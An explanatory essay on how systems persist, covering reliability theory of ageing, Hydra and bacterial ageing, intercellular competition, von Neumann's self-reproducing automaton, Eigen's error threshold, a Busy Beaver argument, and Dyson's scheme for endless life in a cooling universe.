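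Activity alone doesn't determine wear, even in these thermodynamic accounts. *Biological proper time and entropy-cost invariance in cardiac and respiratory lifespan scaling* notes that the entropy cost of a heartbeat can vary with factors such as temperature, inflammation and repair capacity.

Adding parts to a machine can shorten or lengthen its life. If the machine needs all its parts, each extra one is another thing that can break, but spares make it last longer, just as a larger Toom grid holds its message for longer.

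### Losing spare parts

The reliability theory of ageing, which Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova developed from engineering methods, explains how a system can age even if none of its parts do. Suppose a machine has five pumps and works as long as at least one of them does. Each pump has a constant hazard rate k of 1% a year, and nobody replaces the ones that fail. The chance that the machine still works after t years is

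S(t) = 1 − (1 − e^(−kt))⁵.

The machine's hazard rate is about one in 270,000 a year at age 10, one in 1,400 at age 50 and one in 300 at age 100. It rises because machines start with four spare pumps and may have none left when they are old. The hazard rate eventually levels off at 1% a year, when nearly every surviving machine has a single working pump.

With n pumps, the early hazard is about nkⁿtⁿ⁻¹, so it rises as a power of age. Adult human mortality rises exponentially instead, as the actuary Benjamin Gompertz found in 1825. Gavrilov and Gavrilova obtain this pattern by assuming that organisms start life with many defective parts, so the number of working ones varies at random. If that number has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the average early hazard is

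λk e^(−λ) e^(λkt),

which grows by the same factor every year. The formula holds only while most of the parts that worked at the start still work.

Replacing failed parts can keep the machine from aging. If a mechanic replaces each pump an average of one year after it fails, a pump is out of action about 1% of the time, and all five are rarely out at once. After the first few years, the hazard stays at about one in two billion a year. The machine will still fail eventually, because its hazard never falls.

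This assumes that the new pumps are as good as the originals. Organisms make new cells by dividing old ones, which can pass on their damage. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* describes how renewal by cell division counteracts the decline of a network of failure-prone parts but also gives harmful mutations more opportunities to arise.

### Hydra

Hydra, a freshwater polyp a few millimetres long, shows how long an animal can last by renewing itself. In *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra* (2015), Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues followed 2,256 polyps of two species in two laboratories, for a total of 3.9 million days of observation. Staff at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research kept about 1,800 of them in separate dishes at 18 °C and fed them three times a week, according to the institute's *Forever Young* (2015).

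The risk of death did not rise with age in any of the 12 cohorts, and fertility did not systematically decline. In ten cohorts, about one polyp in 167 died each year. At that rate, 5% would still be alive after 500 years. In the other two cohorts, it would take about 3,000 years for survival to fall to 5%.

Nobody has watched a polyp for anywhere near that long. Observation averages less than five years per animal. Cohorts from clones more than 33 years old had no higher mortality than cohorts from young clones, but a clone can be much older than the polyps in it. Slow ageing could also have escaped notice. If mortality doubled every 30 years, it would rise by only about 20% in eight years, which would be hard to detect with about five natural deaths a year.

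The result is still a serious problem for theories in which every species deteriorates after maturity. Archer and Hosken explain the reasoning in *Evolution*. An older animal has already had more of its offspring, so natural selection does less to remove mutations that cause harm late in life. Two of the theories imply that decline should begin soon after sexual maturity, which Hydra can reach in five to ten days, but the polyps showed no decline over eight years.

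A Hydra polyp avoids ageing by constantly replacing its cells rather than by escaping damage. In *Hydra has mammal-like mutation rates facilitating fast adaptation despite its nonaging phenotype*, Sahm, Riege and colleagues found that its mutation rates are similar to those of mammals. But according to the Max Planck Institute, a polyp replaces all its cells within four weeks. Its dividing cells push their neighbours towards the ends of the body, where the animal sheds old cells, or into buds that become offspring. *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra* estimates that a polyp's epithelial cells, which form its body layers, would divide about 300 times in four years.

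An experiment on a related species casts more doubt on the link between activity and wear. In *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis*, researchers kept polyps at 10 °C or 22 °C for four months. Only the cold polyps aged, although cold generally slows metabolism. After 78 days, they had visible ovaries or testes, which in this species are a sign of irreversible ageing. The switch to sexual reproduction therefore seems a likelier cause of the ageing than wear.

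### Bacteria that divide

The bacterium *E. coli* is a rod that divides in the middle, so each daughter cell inherits one old end, or pole, and builds one new one. Stewart, Madden and colleagues (2005), in *Aging and Death in an Organism That Reproduces by Morphologically Symmetric Division*, filmed 94 colonies for up to nine generations and tracked 35,049 cells. Among 7,953 pairs of sisters, the cell with the older pole grew 2.2% more slowly on average. Old-pole cells also produced about 3% less offspring biomass, and the 16 cells that stopped growing tended to have inherited the old pole in more divisions. Biologists had long assumed that bacteria such as *E. coli* did not age, because they have no separate body to wear out.

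Stewart and colleagues found that a bacterium's growth slowed by about 1% each time it divided as the old-pole cell. They calculated that growth would stop after about 100 such divisions, but they had data for only seven in a row. *Bacterial ageing in the absence of external stressors* reports that Wang and colleagues later followed old-pole cells for 200 generations and found no progressive decline after the tenth. *Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* explains that Rang and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that old-pole and new-pole lineages settle at different, steady rates of division.

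Dividing cells can keep their damage at a stable level without any repair. Suppose each cell acquires one unit of damage between divisions, and the old-pole daughter receives 60% of the total. A lineage that always keeps the old pole settles at 1.5 units after each division, because 60% of 2.5 is 1.5. One that always gets the new pole settles at about 0.67. Damage stops accumulating in the old-pole cell because it passes some to its daughters, which a machine that never divides can't do.

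Damage can keep accumulating even while a cell grows steadily. In *Protein aggregation drives cell aging in a size-specific manner in Escherichia coli*, Wagener, Nath and colleagues (2025) followed 487 lineages through 18,756 divisions over 48 hours. They found clumps of misfolded protein in old-pole cells at 67% of divisions, but in only 4% of observations of their daughters. The clumps were about 0.4 micrometres wide at the start and widened by about 0.01 micrometres every hour, while the cells' growth rate remained stable. The old-pole cells also became larger, which seems to have made room for the clumps. It is unclear how long this enlargement could compensate for the damage.

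According to *Spatial and temporal distribution of ribosomes in single cells reveals aging differences*, both the old-pole and new-pole lineages can continue indefinitely in mild conditions. Under damaging conditions, the old-pole lineage can slow to a halt and die while the population continues through the new-pole cells.

### Microbes in ancient sediment

Microbes that barely metabolise have survived for far longer. In 2020 Yuki Morono and colleagues reported reviving microbes from sediment up to 101.5 million years old beneath the South Pacific. The microbes took up food in the laboratory and multiplied.

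The cells may be younger than the sediment, because the microbes may have occasionally divided while buried. They may also have repaired themselves. The finding shows that a trapped population can last about 100 million years on very little energy, but not that an individual cell can. Gietelink Oldenziel gives no source for the example of bacteria that revive after millions of years in Antarctic ice.

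### Competition between cells

Hydra lasts by relying on its own cells to supply replacements. Nelson and Masel (2017) argue in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* that no multicellular organism can do this forever. They distinguish a cell's vigour, which is how much it can do, from its cooperation, which is the share of its output that it devotes to the body. Damage can reduce either.

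If cells don't compete, those that lose vigour stay in place and the body slowly weakens. If they do compete, vigorous cells replace weak ones. But competition also favours cells that stop cooperating, because they save energy, and their descendants spread, most obviously in cancer.

Let α be the fraction of cells whose growth or survival depends on how well they compete, and f a cell's competitive ability, with average f̄. In a body of constant size, average vigour v̄ and average cooperation c̄ change in each step by

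Δv̄ = α cov(v, f)/f̄ − m_v  
Δc̄ = α cov(c, f)/f̄ − m_c.

Here m_v and m_c are the average losses of vigour and cooperation from new damage, and the covariance is positive if cells with more of a trait compete better. If α is zero, vigour falls. If α is above zero, competition can make up for lost vigour, but it worsens the loss of cooperation, because more cooperative cells compete less well and the covariance for cooperation is therefore negative. Changing the amount of competition can slow the decline but not stop it.

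In Nelson and Masel's simulations, a cell had a one in 1,000 chance per step of losing vigour and a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a cheater, a cell that no longer cooperates. Without competition, about half the cells would lose their vigour within 700 steps. A small amount of competition kept more cells healthy for longer, but then cheaters took over. When they set the rate of new cheaters to zero, competition kept a population of healthy cells going indefinitely.

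Observations of animals fit the trade-off. In adult *C. elegans*, a nematode worm, only the germ-line cells, which produce eggs and sperm, still divide, and only they develop tumours. Adult fruit flies get tumours in the gut, where cells still divide, but not in tissues where cells rarely divide.

The argument assumes that most damage affects vigour or cooperation but not both. If the same cells were both weak and uncooperative, competition could remove both faults at once. Something like this happens in the thymus, an organ of the immune system, where fresh cells from the bone marrow displace cells that grow poorly and are prone to cancer. Nelson and Masel reply that this works only while fresh cells keep arriving, and the stem cells that produce them also degrade.

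They also accept that their model doesn't predict how fast organisms age, and that defences against cancer might slow ageing to a negligible rate. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the Hydra results, but it leaves open whether the limit is a century or a million years.

### Replies to the argument

The result depends partly on what kinds of damage mutations cause, and Nelson and Masel acknowledge that the distribution of mutations' effects is generally unknown. The biologist Günter Wagner therefore goes too far when he credits the result with "law-like certainty" on the grounds that it depends only on features intrinsic to life (quoted in Bownds, 2018, *Forget about major life extension*).

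*In the press this week* (Mitteldorf, 2017) objects that mutations in body cells contribute little to human ageing, and attributes ageing instead to inflammation, loss of insulin sensitivity and the shrinking of the thymus. If so, people die of other causes long before they reach Nelson and Masel's limit, but the limit could still exist. Nelson and Masel's definition of damage also includes misfolded proteins and changes in how cells regulate genes, as well as mutations.

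Another reply concerns why lineages survive if bodies can't. Nelson and Masel suggest that lineages last because they pass through a single-celled stage, such as sperm or pollen, in which competition removes weak cells without harming a body. Cheong, Koh and Jones (2018), in *Multicellular survival as a consequence of Parrondo's paradox*, compare this to a result in game theory in which a player wins by alternating between two losing games. They conclude that life persists because of ageing and death, rather than in spite of them. The comparison is flawed because single-celled populations can survive on their own, so one of the two games isn't a losing one. Nelson and Masel make this point in their answer, *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo's paradox* (2018).

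Researchers have since modelled how competition between a body's cells could best be used. Mahadevan (2022), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, proposes that an intermediate level of competition delays ageing the most. *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition* finds that alternating between competition and cooperation can extend life and delay cancer. Postponing ageing in these ways is consistent with Nelson and Masel's argument.

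### Machines whose parts do not compete

Most machines avoid this double bind because their parts don't reproduce. A failing disk in a data centre can't multiply and displace healthy disks. In Nelson and Masel's model, a body without competition between cells declines because nothing replaces its weak cells. Disks don't need to compete, because technicians can test them and replace the bad ones with new ones from a factory.

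The argument could apply to machines that copy themselves. Suppose a colony of repair robots builds its own new members, and a copying error makes one robot spend less time on repairs and more on building copies of itself. Its descendants would spread much as a tumour does. But the robots could compare their instructions with several stored copies before each act of building, and destroy any robot whose instructions differed. With enough error correction, new robots that neglect repairs would arise at a rate close to zero. Nelson and Masel's simulated cells lasted indefinitely under that condition, although the colony would still face a small constant risk.

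A supply of new parts moves the problem of wear to whatever makes them. Someone has to maintain a disk factory, for example, along with its tools and the factories that make those tools. A system that includes all these factories can avoid wearing out only if it can make and replace everything its upkeep requires.

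## Lasting by reproduction

Organisms come closer than any machine to making everything they need to maintain themselves, because a single cell can build another complete cell from simple chemicals. This lets a lineage last without keeping any one body in repair.

### Why a lineage can outlast its members

A parent passes on a description of itself, which is much smaller than its body and easier to protect. An *E. coli* cell contains roughly a hundred billion atoms, but its genome is only about 4.6 million letters long. Each letter is one of four, or two bits, so the whole genome takes up a little over a megabyte. Offspring use the description to build new parts, so they don't depend on the parent's worn ones.

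Copying the description introduces errors, and selection removes many of them, because offspring with badly damaged descriptions tend to die or reproduce less. Unlike a majority vote, selection doesn't have to compare copies to find the errors, but it needs surplus offspring. If one in ten is defective, parents must produce at least ten for every nine the lineage needs.

A lineage can have a chance of lasting forever even though every member dies. Suppose each member independently leaves a random number of surviving offspring, drawn from a Poisson distribution. If the average is one or less, the lineage is certain to die out. If the average is 1.1, a lineage that starts with a single member has about an 18% chance of never ending. A lineage can last forever only if its population grows without limit. If the population has a maximum size, all its members will eventually die out by chance,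 just as a fixed number of backup copies will eventually all be lost.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s, von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. A machine might seem able to build only things simpler than itself, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds from a plan has to contain the plan as well as the tools.

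Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes the first version. The machine floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of parts, including switches, girders, artificial muscles, sensors, and tools for joining and cutting. It has four components:

- a constructor A, which can build any machine from a description of it
- a copier B, which can duplicate any description
- a controller C, which operates A and B in the right order
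- a tape that holds the description of A, B and C.

To reproduce the machine, the controller has the constructor build a new A, B and C from the tape. It also has the copier duplicate the tape, and then attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The new machine now has its own description and can reproduce in the same way.

The constructor follows the tape as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the machine could only follow instructions, the tape would have to describe itself as well as the machine, and that description would need a description of its own, and so on. *From Idea to Reality* explains that copying the tape avoids this infinite regress. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, making proteins from its instructions and duplicating the whole molecule before they divide.

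Instead of building from a description on a tape, the machine could inspect its own parts and copy them directly. Von Neumann objected that inspecting a working machine might set off some of its parts and so change it, whereas a tape stays still while the copier reads it. Using a description also helps a lineage last. If one of the parent's girders has bent, direct copying would reproduce the bend, but building from the description makes a straight girder.

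Errors in the tape are more serious because later generations inherit them. Von Neumann considered a machine with an extra device, D, which plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of D gives them an altered D, and they pass this mutation on to their own offspring.

Von Neumann later moved the design to a grid of cells with 29 possible states each, where simple rules could specify every step. Pesavento describes a working implementation in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The design proves that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it leaves out energy and wear, and in the original version the lake supplies ready-made switches and muscles. A real replicator has to make its own parts and copy its description accurately enough for selection to remove errors as fast as copying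 introduces them.

### Eigen's error threshold

Suppose one sequence reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, and copying gets each of its L letters wrong with probability u. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is about e^(−Lu). The best sequence keeps its place in the population only if it produces perfect copies of itself faster than the mutants reproduce. This means that σe^(−Lu) must be above 1, or

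Lu < ln σ.

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, derived this limit on sequence length, now called the error threshold. If the error rate is 1% per letter, a sequence of 100 letters produces perfect copies 37% of the time, so to persist it must reproduce at least 2.7 times as fast as its mutants. A sequence of 200 letters must reproduce 7.5 times as fast, and one of 1,000 letters 23,000 times as fast. A larger speed advantage allows little extra length, but halving the error rate doubles the maximum length.

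The virus Qβ, which infects *E. coli*, is well within the limit. Its genome is 4,217 letters of RNA, and García-Villada and Drake (2012), in *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*, measured about 9.3 errors per million letters copied, or 0.04 per genome copy. The virus copies its RNA into a complementary strand and then back, so each generation adds about 0.08 errors, and 92% of offspring have no new ones. The best sequence survives if it reproduces at least 8% faster than its mutants. If it reproduced twice as fast as its mutants, the genome could be about 37,000 letters long at the same error rate, nearly nine times its actual length.

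This result depends heavily on the measured error rate. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* cites an older estimate for Qβ of three errors per 10,000 letters, about 30 times higher. At that rate, only 28% of copies would be perfect after one copying step, and over the two copying steps the best sequence would need to reproduce more than twelve times as fast as its mutants.

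Longer genomes need more accurate copying. *Mechanisms of viral mutation* reports that coronaviruses have the longest genomes of any RNA viruses, at 30,000 to 33,000 letters, and are the only ones known to proofread their copies. *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2* reports that the virus that causes COVID-19 makes 0.5 to 15 errors per million letters when it copies its genome in cells, but that its copying enzyme makes about one error per thousand letters in tests without proofreading or repair. At one error per thousand letters, a 30,000-letter genome would gain an average of 30 errors per copy, and only about one copy in 10¹³ would have none.

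*E. coli* has a genome about a thousand times as long as Qβ's, and its error rate per letter is about 100,000 times lower. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* estimates this rate at 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per generation, or one changed letter in about 2,400 cell divisions. Self-copying computer programs show a similar pattern. In *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, researchers let populations of 3,600 such programs evolve for 200,000 generations, and the populations with higher error rates tended to end up with shorter genomes.

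Early life faced a difficulty that *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires proteins, proteins require a long genome to encode them, and a long genome requires accurate copying. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls a 1% error rate optimistic for early replicators. That rate would limit their genomes to about 100 letters, enough to encode a protein of only 33 amino acids.

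Part of the answer may be that some errors do no harm. A formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* implies that if half of all mutations are harmless, a sequence can be about twice as long and keep its function, though its letters can still change. RNA can also act as an enzyme, so the first replicators may not have needed proteins.

A lineage can survive crossing the threshold, though without its fastest-reproducing sequence. In an example from *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005), type A leaves three offspring and type B leaves two, but A is twice as vulnerable to mutation. Mutants of A become B, and mutants of B die. When half of A's offspring and a quarter of B's are mutants, each type leaves 1.5 accurate copies of itself. At any higher mutation rate, B replaces A, but the population goes extinct only when more than half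 of B's offspring are mutants.

### Muller's ratchet

Even below the error threshold, a population can lose its best sequence by chance. In a population that reproduces without sex, the group with the fewest harmful mutations may all die or leave only mutated offspring in some generation. That group is then gone for good, unless a rare mutation reverses an earlier one. The group with one more mutation is now the best, until it is lost in the same way. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller and the device that turns in only one direction.

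Large populations slow the ratchet. In the standard model, each offspring gains U harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces reproduction by a fraction s. In a population of N, the group with the fewest harmful mutations has about Ne^(−U/s) members. If U is 0.1 and s is 2%, that group has about seven members in a population of a thousand, so it soon dies out by chance. In a population of a million, it has about 6,700 members and would take an extremely long time to die out.

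Recombination, the mixing of genes from different individuals, can rebuild the lost group. Suppose two parents each carry one harmful mutation, on different chromosomes, and each passes its mutation on half the time. A quarter of their offspring then inherit neither. Without recombination, each parent would pass its mutation to all its descendants. Bacteria reproduce without sex, but many take up DNA from other cells, which can have a similar effect.

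Neither remedy makes selection perfect. Chance largely determines whether a mutation spreads when its effect on reproduction is much smaller than one divided by the population size. This also limits how accurate copying can become, because once errors are rare, further improvement brings too little benefit for selection to favour it reliably.

### What four billion years of descent have preserved

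Life has lasted about four billion years, but mutation would have erased every genome long ago without selection. If a line of bacteria had divided a hundred times a year and mutated at the rate measured in *E. coli*, each letter of its genome would have changed about 36 times on average over that period. Any sequence still recognisable must therefore have lasted because changes to it were harmful and selection removed them.

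Some genetic sequences have lasted with little change. All known cells build proteins with ribosomes, and parts of the ribosome's RNA are nearly the same in bacteria, plants and animals. One stretch of about 19 letters varies so little that microbiologists use it to find ribosomal genes in samples of unknown organisms. The genetic code, which matches three-letter groups to amino acids, is also almost universal.

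A protein's function can outlast its original amino acid sequence. Two proteins can do the same job and fold into similar shapes even though most of their amino acids differ. Selection preserves the shape and the chemistry, which many different sequences can provide.

No organism's whole design has lasted that long. Some fossil cyanobacteria nearly two billion years old look much like living ones, but their genomes and internal chemistry may differ. Most species that ever lived have died out, and those alive today descend from ancestors with very different bodies.

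Those changes helped the lineages survive. Eigen notes that a population that copied itself perfectly could not evolve, and that the best error rate for evolution is close to the highest the population can tolerate. If a lineage preserved one design exactly, any change in its surroundings that the design couldn't handle would be a common-mode risk, threatening all its members.

### The Busy Beaver argument

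Two posts by the same author on the online forum LessWrong argue that a system gives up most of its potential computing power in order to persist. The first is a sketch published in September 2025, and the second, *We Die Because it's a Computational Necessity*, tries to correct the sketch's many errors.

The argument uses the Busy Beaver function Σ(n), the largest output that any program of at most n bits can produce before it halts. No algorithm can calculate Σ(n) for every n, and it eventually outgrows every function that an algorithm can calculate. A related measure, the longest that a simple machine with a given number of internal states can run before it halts, shows how fast such functions grow. It is 47,176,870 steps for five states, and for six it is greater than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

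Suppose a replicator has n bits and needs k of them for reproduction. That leaves n − k bits for other work, so it can produce at most Σ(n − k) in one generation, whereas a program that doesn't reproduce can produce up to Σ(n). According to the posts, the ratio Σ(n − k)/Σ(n) gets arbitrarily close to zero. If it always stayed above some fixed positive number c, adding k bits would never multiply Σ by more than 1/c, so Σ could grow no faster than exponentially. But Σ outgrows every exponential, so the ratio must fall below c, however small c is.

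The proof is valid, but it shows only that the ratio falls this low at some sizes, and it may be much higher at others. If k is large enough, the ratio approaches zero as n grows. This is because a program can run another program, whose output has length L, and then produce an output of length 2^L. Doing so takes a fixed number of extra bits, m, so Σ(n) is at least 2^Σ(n−m), and any k of at least m is large enough.

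Even this stronger result doesn't show that lasting systems must be unintelligent. Any program that sets aside k bits has the same loss, even if it uses them to store a photograph. A replicator can make up the loss by having k more bits, just as von Neumann's machine can carry an extra device D. A huge output also isn't a sign of intelligence, since a program can produce one by printing a very long string of 1s. And Σ(n) is a maximum for a single run, while a lineage can keep working generation after generation. If each generation added one symbol to a permanent record that could grow without limit, the record would eventually exceed Σ(n).

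The revised essay finds no such collapse for machines with limited memory. A machine with n − k writable bits has 2^(n−k) possible states, and after passing through them all it must halt or repeat itself. If it runs out of time before then, reproduction does not reduce its output. If it has more than enough time, reproduction reduces its output by a factor of at most about 2^k. Passing through every state of 200 bits at a billion steps per second would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years, so in this model any realistic replicator runs out of time first and loses no output.

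The essay also argues that a replicator can't use methods that destroy its own description. Some cells in the body do use such methods. Some immune cells permanently cut out pieces of their DNA to make new antibodies, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei to make room for haemoglobin. The essay concludes that complex life needs a protected line of reproductive cells and a body of disposable ones, and predicts that advanced AI will likewise keep a frozen core and create temporary sub-agents.

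This constrains anything that holds the only copy of its own description, but a backup elsewhere removes that limit. The constraint also doesn't mean the whole organism must die, since an animal such as Hydra can replace the cells it discards.

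## Endless activity on a finite store of energy

A system that repairs itself forever at a fixed temperature needs infinite energy, whether it lasts as one body or as a lineage. But the universe cools as it expands, and the minimum heat released in erasing a bit, known as Landauer's bound, falls in proportion to temperature. A civilisation could spend half of its energy now, a quarter when its surroundings were half as warm, an eighth when they were a quarter as warm, and so on. Each stage would allow as many erasures as the one before, so a finite store of energy would be enough for an infinite number. *Universe creation on a computer* uses an integral to make the same point, that the total energy used can be finite even if the total of energy divided by temperature is infinite.

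In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how living things might exploit this. He considered a society with a finite supply of matter and energy in a universe that expands forever at an ever slower rate, and concluded that the society could have an infinite number of thoughts.

### Living more slowly in the cold

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. On this assumption, minds could move into bodies suited to the cold. His example was a cloud of charged dust grains, like the one in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. If consciousness needed flesh and blood, life would need warmth and liquid water, and would end when the fuel ran out.

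His *biological scaling hypothesis* describes how such a body would behave. Suppose someone copies a creature, quantum state by quantum state, so that

H_c = λUHU⁻¹.

Here H is the creature's Hamiltonian, which gives its possible energies and determines how it changes over time. H_c is the copy's Hamiltonian, and U matches the states of one to the states of the other. Every energy in the copy is λ times the corresponding energy in the original. The hypothesis is that if the temperature of the surroundings is also multiplied by λ, the copy is alive and has the same experiences, but does everything at λ times the speed.

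Quantum mechanics makes this hypothesis plausible. The rate at which a system changes is proportional to its energies, so halving them all halves the speed of every process. The disturbance from heat depends on the ratio of energy to temperature, which stays the same if the temperature is halved too. The hypothesis compares different creatures, each built for its own temperature, so it doesn't apply to a single lizard on a cold day, whose metabolism falls much faster than its temperature.

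Nobody has tested the hypothesis, and it does not explain how to build the copy. Constants of nature fix the energy levels of an atom, so the same atoms in the same arrangement could not have energy levels half as high. The copy would need different parts that interact more weakly.

If the hypothesis is right, clock time is a poor measure of how much a creature experiences. Dyson replaced it with *subjective time*,

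u(t) = f ∫₀ᵗ θ(t′) dt′,

where θ is the creature's temperature and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. A creature at 300 kelvin, roughly human body temperature, has one "moment of consciousness" per second, and one at 3 kelvin has one every 100 seconds.

He also defined a creature's complexity, Q, as the entropy it produces per moment. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, which makes Q about 10²³ bits. For the whole of humanity he estimated 10³³ bits. The power a creature needs is then

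m = kfQθ².

One factor of θ comes from the speed of thought and the other from the heat released for each unit of entropy. At 150 kelvin, a creature thinks half as fast as it would at 300 kelvin and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

### Hibernation

A creature must also get rid of its heat, which in empty space it can do only by radiating. Dyson proved that the maximum power a body containing N electrons can radiate at temperature θ is proportional to Nθ³. If the temperature halves, the creature's metabolic rate falls to a quarter, but the maximum it can radiate falls to an eighth. Below some minimum temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could lose it. If it can't cool further, it can't reduce its power further, and its energy eventually runs out.

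Dyson gives the minimum temperature as 10⁻¹² × Q/N kelvin, but this figure appears to be wrong. It leaves out the electron's rest energy, equivalent to about six billion kelvin, which his formula includes. The formula gives about 0.007 × Q/N kelvin. He put Q/N for humanity and the Earth's biosphere at 10⁻⁹, so the minimum would be about 7 × 10⁻¹² kelvin instead of 10⁻²¹. His argument depends only on the existence of some minimum, so this correction doesn't affect it.

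His way round the limit is hibernation. The society is awake for a fraction g of the time. While it sleeps, its metabolism almost stops, but its radiator stays warm and goes on shedding heat from the last waking period. Subjective time and average power become

u = f ∫ gθ dt and m = kfQgθ².

If g falls in proportion to θ, average heat production falls as θ³, as fast as the limit on radiation, so the society need never overheat. Suppose that both fall with time as t^(−α). Then

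subjective time ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt  
energy used ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt.

As with the hazard rates earlier, the integral of t^(−s) over all future time is finite only if s is above 1. So subjective time is infinite if 2α is at most 1, and the energy used is finite if 3α is above 1. Both hold when α is above 1/3 and at most 1/2. (Dyson leaves out 1/2, where subjective time still grows without limit, but only as log t.) The society must also stay warmer than the background radiation, since heat flows only towards something colder. In Dyson's universe the radiation eventually cools as 1/t, so it stays well below the society's temperature.

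Dyson chose α = 3/8 as an example. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, the society's temperature would be about 9.5 kelvin. It would be awake 3% of the time, and each waking moment would take 32 seconds. The society's total subjective time grows as t^(1/4), so it increases tenfold when the universe becomes 10,000 times older.

The total energy the society uses over all time equals its starting power multiplied by eight times the present age of the universe. It will have used half of that energy by the time the universe is 256 times its present age, and the other half is enough to sustain it forever after.

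For a society as complex as present humanity, Dyson put the total energy at 6 × 10³⁷ ergs, or 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which he compared to the Sun's output over eight hours. The Sun radiates about 3.83 × 10³³ ergs a second, so it emits that much in just under four and a half hours. Dyson may have calculated the eight hours without rounding, since his formula gives about 10³⁸ ergs if the universe is ten billion years old, and the Sun radiates that much in 7.6 hours. Either amount is tiny by astronomical standards. Dyson estimated that a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

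### Collecting more energy

Twenty years later, Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that endless life is implausible in any expanding universe. They adopted Dyson's scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument and looked for other ways the scheme could fail.

They first calculated that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, even in an infinite universe. Expansion spreads out matter and radiation, and weakens radiation further by stretching its wavelength. Gravity can pull in matter only from a limited region, except in a universe balanced exactly between expansion and collapse, where matter keeps gathering until it falls into black holes. Machines sent to collect distant matter lose speed as space expands. A black hole absorbing radiation could grow without limit only if it started with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

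Barrow and Hervik describe a possible exception in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*. If a universe expands slightly faster in some directions than in others, light travelling in different directions cools at different rates, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. In some universes of this kind, the total entropy produced, and so the information processed, grows without limit. But their formula applies to a region that expands with the universe. The share of that region's light reaching a machine of fixed size would fall too quickly for the total to be infinite.

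Dyson's scheme already assumes a finite supply, so that limit alone does not rule it out. But the limit does mean that a society whose energy needs do not fall fast enough can't make up the difference by collecting more. The society also has a finite number of particles from which to build bodies and memories.

### Waking up

A hibernating society needs an alarm clock that keeps running while it sleeps. Krauss and Starkman point out that a clock subject to the scaling hypothesis has its own minimum temperature, and therefore a minimum power. The clock can't avoid this limit by hibernating, because something else would then have to wake it.

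In an article for *Scientific American*, Krauss and Starkman describe an alarm clock that doesn't need constant power. Two balls start far apart, move towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. Releasing them more slowly allows a longer sleep. If the sleep is long enough, their speed has to be so low and so exact that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes their positions too uncertain, and they may miss each other. Krauss and Starkman accept that a better design might avoid this problem, but nobody had found one that would work forever on finite energy.

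Heat alone doesn't rule out such a design. Under the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, a steadily running clock needs at least 200 kT to time an interval of any length to within 10%. If each cycle of sleep and waking lasts 1% of the age of the universe at the time, and the temperature follows Dyson's example, the minimum energies for infinitely many alarms add up to only about 270 times the first. A real clock might use far more.

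Failure is a more serious problem than power. Krauss and Starkman argue that any clock made of a finite number of particles eventually breaks, and that the society then sleeps forever because nobody is awake to repair it. They add that the same argument applies to the living beings.

The scaling hypothesis strengthens this objection. If everything inside a creature slows by the same factor, its internal accidents become rarer by that factor too, and the hazard per moment of experience stays the same. At a constant hazard, a society has a chance of lasting forever only if it keeps adding copies, as in Sandberg and Armstrong's scheme, and a society with finite matter can't keep doing that. Dyson's calculation therefore shows that such a society need not run out of energy, but not that it has a chance of lasting forever. This holds in any expanding universe, whether or not the expansion accelerates.

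### Losing touch with the surroundings

Krauss and Starkman also calculate that a finite body will absorb only a finite number of photons from the cosmic background, because the photons thin out so quickly. After some point it will probably never absorb another. This is true whether or not the expansion accelerates.

The loss of contact matters most for reversible computation, which can avoid dissipating energy only if the computer stays in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings. It matters less for hibernation, because a radiator can emit photons into a dark sky without receiving any.

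Emitting radiation also becomes harder as the society cools. In Dyson's example, the society reaches a billionth of a kelvin after about 10⁴¹ years. Radiation from a body at that temperature has a typical wavelength of about 2,900 kilometres, and Dyson's formula for the maximum power fails when the wavelength is much larger than the radiator. The society would therefore need an enormous radiator, which would have to keep growing as the society cooled further.

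### Erasure and the ladder of states

A mind with finite memory must eventually erase something to make room for new thoughts, and erasing memory releases heat. Krauss and Starkman conclude that no living thing can rely on reversible computation alone, because it must clear its memory to observe the world and to start new calculations.

This objection doesn't rule out endless activity in a universe that cools forever, because infinitely many erasures can take a finite amount of energy, as in the example at the start of this section. It does rule it out if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density, because the universe then has a minimum temperature above zero and each erasure takes at least a fixed amount of energy. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimate that a civilisation in such a universe could collect at most 3.5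 × 10⁶⁷ joules and process about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits with it.

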